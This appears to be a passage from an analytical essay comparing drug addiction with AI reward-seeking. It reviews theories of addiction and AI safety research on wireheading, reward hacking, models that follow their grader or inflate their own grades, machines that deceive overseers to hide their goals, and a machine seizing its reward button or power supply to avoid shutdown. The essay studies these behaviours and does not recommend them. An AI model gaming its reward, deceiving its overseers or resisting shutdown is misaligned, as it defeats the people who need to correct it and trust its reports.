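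He did start looking two weeks later. A burst of appetite, Ainslie's other explanation for temporary preferences, could account for this. If craving doubles what the cocaine is worth to him, its value is 3.33 even when it is two days away. Ainslie adds that people seem not to foresee some of their future appetites, perhaps because thinking about an appetite can arouse it.

Heyman cites evidence that people with addictions discount delayed rewards differently from other drug users. But they may have done so before they took any drugs. If so, the difference would help explain who becomes addicted, not what drugs do to people.

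### The unwilling addict

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined an addict who hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants not to, but he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Frankfurt contrasted him with a willing addict, who is just as addicted but is glad to want the drug.

The man who deleted his dealer's number looks like what Frankfurt called an unwilling addict, which helps explain why his own wish to stop seemed the right standard for judging him. But the philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu doubt that we can tell which desire is really the addict's own. They argue that addictive desires are just strong appetites, and that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them.

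In *Savulescu and Foddy* (University at Buffalo, 2020), an online discussion of their view, Stephen Kershnar imagines a Spartan who wants heroin as badly as any addict but is disciplined enough never to take it. He thinks, with some hesitation, that the Spartan isn't addicted. If he is right, addiction requires trouble controlling what one does about a strong desire, not just the desire itself.

Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, think few addicts are helpless in the way Frankfurt described his unwilling addict. They quote an alcoholic who supposedly told William James that he would walk past a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. They reply that real addicts would go around the cannon or wait for a lull in the firing. Airline pilots and anaesthetists are remarkably good at quitting when their employers have caught them using drugs and they will lose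 their jobs if they fail a random test.

On this view, a craving differs from an ordinary wish because it doesn't go away when the person learns that the drug is harmful. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg, by contrast, will probably stop wanting to if they learn it isn't worth seeing. People weigh most desires when deciding what to do, but a craving is closer to an intention, because it leads to action unless the person stops it. People do have the self-control to stop it, though using it is tiring, and they use it more when they expect it to work and to bring a clear benefit. A vague worry about health is a poor motive because one more dose never seems to make much difference, so a pilot who would lose their licence over a failed drug test has a better reason to abstain.

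### Three explanations of the same relapse

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts can be rational. In their model, using a drug makes later use more attractive and leaves the user worse off overall. The user foresees both effects and chooses the plan with the highest total value, discounting the future at a constant rate. Some drug users do plan this way. *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* reports that some go through withdrawal on purpose to lower their tolerance, so that they need less of the drug afterwards and can spend less on it.

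The model can explain both why the man quits and why he relapses, if his circumstances change in between. It doesn't explain why he deleted the number. With constant discounting, he would expect to stick to his plan unless something new happened, so he would have no reason to make cocaine harder to get.

Heyman also thinks addicts choose, but that they choose badly because they consider one occasion at a time. Suppose a sober day is worth 6 to the man and a day with cocaine is worth 7, but each day of use in the past ten days lowers today's value by 0.3, whether or not he uses cocaine today.

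| Days of use in the past ten | Sober day | Day with cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

On any given day, using cocaine is worth 1 more to a user than staying sober. If he always takes the better option, his days end up being worth 4 each, when they could have been worth 6 if he had always stayed sober. To quit, he has to accept a worse day today, and his days won't be worth more than 4 until the fifth sober day. Heyman thinks people escape this trap when they start to judge whole ways of living rather than single days, for example because they have become parents.

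Holton and Berridge object that if addiction were ordinary choice, people who had come through withdrawal should be the least likely to use drugs. They no longer have withdrawal to avoid, and they know firsthand what addiction is like. Yet they are much more likely to take up drugs than people who never started. That comparison is not quite fair, because people who never started may have had different friends, temperaments or problems all along. Ordinary choice could also lead to relapse in Heyman's example, because after ten sober days the man is back in the first row of the table, where cocaine is still worth 7 and sobriety 6.

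But the example doesn't explain why he would return to judging one day at a time just when he sees a familiar corner. Holton and Berridge can explain this better, because on their account the corner triggers a craving that his knowledge of the harm doesn't weaken. Their account is less good at predicting when he will give in. They admit that they don't have even the beginnings of a theory of how craving and self-control interact, so their account fits his relapse and his continued abstinence equally well.

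The success of payments and drug tests is consistent with both Heyman's view and the opposing view, since both allow addicts to respond to incentives. The views differ on whether a craving is one more consideration in a choice or something a person has to hold back while choosing. One could test this by changing what users believe about a drug's effects and measuring whether their cravings weaken as much as their stated plans to use it.

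### What low rates leave open

About four in five people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. This is good evidence that neither its false reward signal nor the changes it makes in the brain usually lead to addiction. But the fifth who do become dependent are exceptions to the claim that a fixed reward system always keeps learned goals in bounds.

A fixed reward system doesn't explain why some people escape addiction, either. As far as anyone knows, the veterans Robins studied had the same inborn rewards in Vietnam as in the United States, but a fifth of them had signs of heroin dependence in Vietnam and about 1 percent were addicted back in the United States. The price of heroin, the way they took it and the people around them had changed. A low rate of addiction therefore doesn't show what would happen to the same people somewhere with cheaper drugs and fewer reasons to refuse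 them.

Some people avoid drugs, use them moderately or quit because of learned goals, such as keeping a job or a sister's trust. Drug use can destroy both, and a man who has already lost them has less reason to refuse the next time someone offers him cocaine.

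## What AI safety researchers infer from addiction

AI safety researchers have drawn different lessons from addiction. Some think it shows how easily a machine could become fixated on its reward. Others point to the people who never try cocaine, and conclude that learners don't generally aim at reward.

### A reward button on the wall

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes (2025) considers a machine that is rewarded when someone presses a button on the wall. He expects a brain-like machine to want more presses after the first few, much as people may want a drug again after a few doses. Its owner could then offer to press the button in return for work. In one of his examples, the owner gives the machine $100,000 and promises to press the button if the machine turns the money into $1 billion and a year of checking finds that it broke no laws.

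Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, because a capable enough machine would seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere. He analyses it because he expects people to try it.

For the plan to work, the machine must experience some button presses, since people become addicted by taking drugs, not by hearing about them. It must see someone press the button just before the reward arrives, so that it learns to value the press. Any other drives, such as curiosity, must be much weaker than the button. Byrnes suggests switching them off and resetting the machine's learned values to zero beforehand.

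He doesn't think this would take millions of presses, although the Go program AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to play well. After one delicious meal, a person can book another table at the same restaurant and work out which bus to take to get there.

Under the learning rule, competing goals seem to matter more than the number of presses. Suppose a press is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After three presses, the button's learned value is 0.27, which is enough to make it the top goal of a machine that values nothing else. If the machine already values some project at 0.5, the button needs seven presses to overtake it. If it values the project at 1.5, the button can't overtake it, because the button's learned value never exceeds 1.

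This fits the findings that most people who try cocaine don't become dependent and that nearly all of Lenoir's rats preferred sweet water to cocaine. But people and rats all have other drives, so addiction can't show what would happen to a learner that had none.

A commenter on the essay objected that addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, and that a clever machine might likewise see its craving for the button as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it. Byrnes replied that the wish to stop comes from competing drives, which his plan switches off. He compared the result to depression, in which music, friends and everything else lose their appeal.

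The reply fits the man who deleted his dealer's number, whose wish to stop came from other things he cared about. It also means the machine would be more like Frankfurt's willing addict than like him.

The commenter also suggested that the machine might come to want something similar to pressing the button, as some addicts look for a better drug. Byrnes thinks a machine that keeps learning would soon correct this. If it started pressing other red buttons, it would get no reward and lose interest. That seems right for a button that gives a reward every time, though gamblers show that disappointment corrects values less reliably when rewards are random.

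### Weak and strong wireheading drives

The goal of Byrnes's machine is for someone to press the button, which is different from a goal of receiving the reward signal. Similarly, a hungry person can want dinner without thinking about its effect on their brain.

In his earlier series, Byrnes distinguishes two strengths of desire for reward itself. A learner with a weak wireheading drive wants reward among other things, and one with a strong drive cares about almost nothing else. In people, wanting reward roughly means wanting to feel good. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive, but hardly anyone has the strong one.

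In his explanation, a learner can want reward for its own sake only if it has a concept of reward and that concept has become valuable. Value mostly goes to whatever the learner is thinking about when the reward arrives, and someone eating pizza is usually thinking about pizza. Once pizza predicts the reward, blocking keeps the idea of feeling good from also gaining much value.

Byrnes also explains why a learner may not seek a reward it has never experienced. He has never taken cocaine, and although he knows it would give him intense feelings, he has no desire to try it. A learner judges a plan by its current values, and direct experience changes those values much more than hearsay does. A machine could therefore understand exactly how to break into its own reward system and still have no motivation to do it.

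The human evidence suggests that this protection is limited. Many of the soldiers Robins studied used heroin in Vietnam, and curiosity or the example of friends could have been enough to make them try it before they had learned its value. A machine might likewise tamper with its reward once out of curiosity, and it would then have experienced the result.

### Do learners aim at reward?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning probably won't produce machines whose main goal is reward. In his view, reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot becomes more inclined to notice rubbish and pick it up. It has no obvious reason to press the reward button itself, because that would train it to press buttons and wouldn't get the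 rubbish picked up.

Turner uses cocaine to challenge a common reading of some mathematical theorems, which guarantee that certain learners will find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Suppose cocaine is worth 100 and is ten steps away, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. As the learner updates the value of each step from the next, the value of heading for the cocaine from its current position rises to about 35. If everything nearby is worth 20, the learner goes for the cocaine. Turner points out that people's learning doesn't force them to travel the world for cocaine. The guarantee would require a learner to try everything, and a real machine that did so would soon destroy itself.

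This shows that reward doesn't have to become a learner's goal, but it still could. Turner accepts that some people care strongly about reward and many care about it a little. He also advises keeping the reward button away from a machine until the machine can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from babies.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a learner's behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan. On Byrnes's account, the brain plans with such a model, so people are an awkward example for Turner's argument even though they seem to illustrate it. Byrnes sees no conflict with his own essay, because Turner denies that a machine will inevitably want the reward button, while Byrnes argues that its designers can make it want the button if they try.

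Even if no machine aims at reward, training might still favour machines that tamper with the reward signal. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and overwriting the signal could earn more than any amount of work on the intended task. A machine trained this way might have no concept of reward, only a goal concerning a number in a particular part of the computer's memory.

People may avoid stimulating their reward circuitry directly because that circuitry is simple. It can't predict the effect of an electrode before someone turns on the current, but the rest of the brain can, so the person can stay away. On this view, addiction occurs when the rest of the brain fails to predict what a drug will do, and the reward circuitry then changes what the person wants. This explains the first few doses better than relapse, since someone looking for a new dealer already knows what cocaine does to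 them.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a similar division between an agent that acts on its present desires and a process that keeps adjusting those desires to match the reward function. Together they maximise reward, but the agent by itself pursues only what it already wants. The process can learn only from what the agent does, so an agent that never tampers with its reward gets no reward for tampering and doesn't learn to value it.

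Turner returned to the question in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Language models often cheat on their tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner thinks this shows that they find unintended solutions, not that they care about the reward signal. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

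Still, he now considers reward-seeking machines more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that learners acquire other goals before they know what reward is, as children come to value their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may have thoughts about it that the later training can strengthen.

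### Following the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded one style of programming while another authority, such as the user, preferred a different style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used the first style 70 percent of the time and the second did so 30 percent of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 points.

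The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. Late in the run, the model's honesty in two tests also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To check the method, the researchers tried it on a different model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

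These results don't refute Turner's narrower claim, because a model might follow the grader's preferences as a means to some other goal. But they make hearsay look less harmless, since documents about graders changed what these models did, whereas reading neuroscience papers didn't make Byrnes want cocaine. Earlier training had probably already made the models responsive to graders, so they only had to learn from the documents what graders liked, much as someone who already wants cocaine only has to hear about a new dealer.

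### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested two small language models under three conditions. In the first, a model had direct control of its reward: it answered a question, graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and received that grade as its reward. In the second, the reward came from an outside score. In the third, the model graded itself, but only the outside score determined its reward.

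The effect was strongest when Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles. When the model's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside scoring, both were about 0.20. Part of the gap between reward and accuracy was overconfidence, because the model overrated its summaries by about 0.55 even when its grades didn't affect its reward. When they did, it overrated them by about 0.92, so control of the reward seems to have added roughly 0.37.

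Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, when the models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 percent of the answers right. Controlling the reward therefore didn't always stop a model from doing useful work, just as some people use drugs and keep their jobs.

Africa and Ting also prove that cheating is the best policy for earning reward if it always brings the maximum. If honest work earns at most 0.2 and cheating gets a perfect grade, which earns 1, each honest answer earns at least 0.8 less than cheating would. Training made high grades more common because they earned reward, much as Turner describes. This didn't require the models to understand the proof or want reward.

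The experiment used small models and an easy form of cheating, and larger models might behave differently. But it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a fixed reward system is enough to keep learned goals in bounds, because neither the learning rule nor the rule that reward equals the grade ever changed.

### Reward as misleading evidence

Paul de Font-Reaulx of the University of Michigan thinks a rational learner could refuse manufactured reward. He argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that a reward signal is evidence about basic value, his term for what the mind tries to obtain. The mind uses reward signals to estimate basic value, just as it uses signals from the eye to judge how far away an object is. On this view, a drug's reward signal is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know what causes it.

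Ordinary learning can find the right values if the signal equals basic value on average. But suppose a sugary meal has a basic value of 0.2 and always produces a signal of 1. The learning rule will settle on a value of 1, and eating more meals won't correct it. Someone who knows the signal is 0.8 too high can subtract 0.8. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

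Addicts often can't fully make this correction, because they may still crave a drug after learning that it is harmful. The comparison with illusions may still hold, since an illusion can look the same after someone learns the truth. A person can act on a line's measured length instead of how long it looks, and can also refuse a drug while craving it. But the comparison is better at describing what a rational learner should do than at predicting what an addict will do.

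A machine that discounts false rewards needs some basis for deciding which rewards are false. Its reward function and standard learning rule don't supply one, so an evaluator would have to check the machine's beliefs about basic value as well.

### Addicts compared with deceptive machines

Nadia Mir-Montazeri and Jan Kirchner compare people with addictions to machines that deceive their overseers. Mir-Montazeri, a doctor who has worked on a psychiatric ward, combines several patients into a man they call Dave. Dave began using drugs, mostly heroin, at 14 and later became homeless. He would return to his family in tears and ask to sleep on the couch. They would take him in, believing he had changed, and a few days later he would disappear with their money and valuables.

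In their explanation, Dave needs shelter and money from people who won't help if they think he will buy drugs, so he has a reason to convince them that he has stopped, even if he doesn't enjoy lying. A machine that needed its overseers' cooperation could have the same reason to hide its goals.

The comparison draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think addicts pursue three of the five aims he lists, including getting resources and protecting their goal from change. Addicts may not protect their goal deliberately, but spending time with other users helps keep it in place. They don't generally try to become more intelligent, which is another of Bostrom's aims.

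Some AI safety researchers also draw parallels with addiction treatment. Medication that reduces craving resembles editing a machine's motivations, and methadone resembles offering it a less harmful goal. Group therapy resembles having machines watch one another for misbehaviour, which works only if most of them are trustworthy.

They state several limits to the comparison. Addiction tends to reduce people's cognitive ability, which restricts the harm they can do. People also understand other people fairly easily, so comparing machines to addicts could make machines seem more familiar than they are. Addicts' deception doesn't quite fit the technical idea of a machine that behaves well to avoid modification during training, because addicts face no comparable threat. Many people without addictions also deceive others.

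The comparison also relies on clinical experience, which leaves out the many addicts who quit without treatment. Even patients aren't always single-minded about the drug, since some stop using it when offered vouchers.

A broken promise doesn't prove deception. In the example of the party, the man sincerely preferred the job until the cocaine was close. If a machine promises to behave and later doesn't, it may have lied, or its priorities may have changed with the situation. Better lie detection would help only if it had lied.

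### A means that becomes an end

People may first take a drug to relax or relieve pain and later want it for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a small mathematical example to show how badly a machine can go wrong if its reward function confuses a means with an end.

The machine moves between three states. It normally waits in a common state that brings no reward. At each step there, it has a small chance, ε, of moving to a means, which brings a reward of −1 per step. It can stay at the means for any number of steps or move on to the end, which brings a large reward, M. It then returns to the common state.

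Suppose ε is 1/100 and M is 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the machine a reward of 5 for each step at the means.

| What the machine does | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps going to the end | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the means | −1 | 5 |

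The machine stays at the means permanently, which is the worst it can do by the true standard. The mistaken reward here is 5, but any reward above about 0.99 would have the same effect, even though the end is worth 100.

Marklund and colleagues show how this mistake can arise when a machine infers rewards from people's choices. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, and a common method would take that to mean they like vegetables more. Similarly, in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the function rewarded it for getting there.

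This looks like addiction, but the machine is learning correctly from a faulty reward function. The closest human parallel is sweetness, which evolution made rewarding as a means to nourishment. A sensitized cocaine user may have an intact reward function, so we learn little from the example about how a drug changes from a means to an end. The example does weaken the case for trusting a machine because of its reward function, since an evaluator could easily overlook an error this large and then make it permanent.

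### Where brains and machines differ

A designer can save a copy of a machine's reward code and check regularly that it hasn't changed. Nobody can do this for a brain, where repeated drug use may move a set point or amplify the response to a cue. This strengthens the case for vouching for machines, because an evaluator can verify the argument's one premise about change. The same check works for the learning rule's code. But the program on the ladder and the models that graded themselves would also have passed, because the check detects only changes and their rules were wrong from the start.

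Impairment weakens the case, because someone who uses heroin heavily may become worse at planning and earning money, while a machine can keep all its abilities as it pursues reward. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that reward may even make a machine more capable if its designers reward it for skilful work.

Byrnes warns against picturing a wireheading machine as a person in a drugged stupor. Before wireheading, the machine could foresee that people would shut it down and repair it, so it might first try to take control of its power supply. This makes the consequences of a bad goal worse, though it doesn't make one more likely to form. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner mention giving a machine less computing power as its accumulated reward grows. This would imitate the human limit, but it would also handicap a machine that had earned its reward legitimately.

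Designers can also prepare for exploits, whereas evolution couldn't prepare brains for purified cocaine. Before releasing a machine, they can let it grade itself or leave its reward code open to editing, and see what happens. Such tests strengthen the case, but only for exploits that someone has thought of. A capable machine that keeps learning could discover new exploits by itself, without having to wait for them as people waited for chemists to purify cocaine.

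Passing such a test is also weaker evidence if the machine behaves well only because it believes a grader is rewarding good behaviour. One test run wouldn't be enough, because learners with the same design and training can turn out differently, as the mice that pressed for light did.
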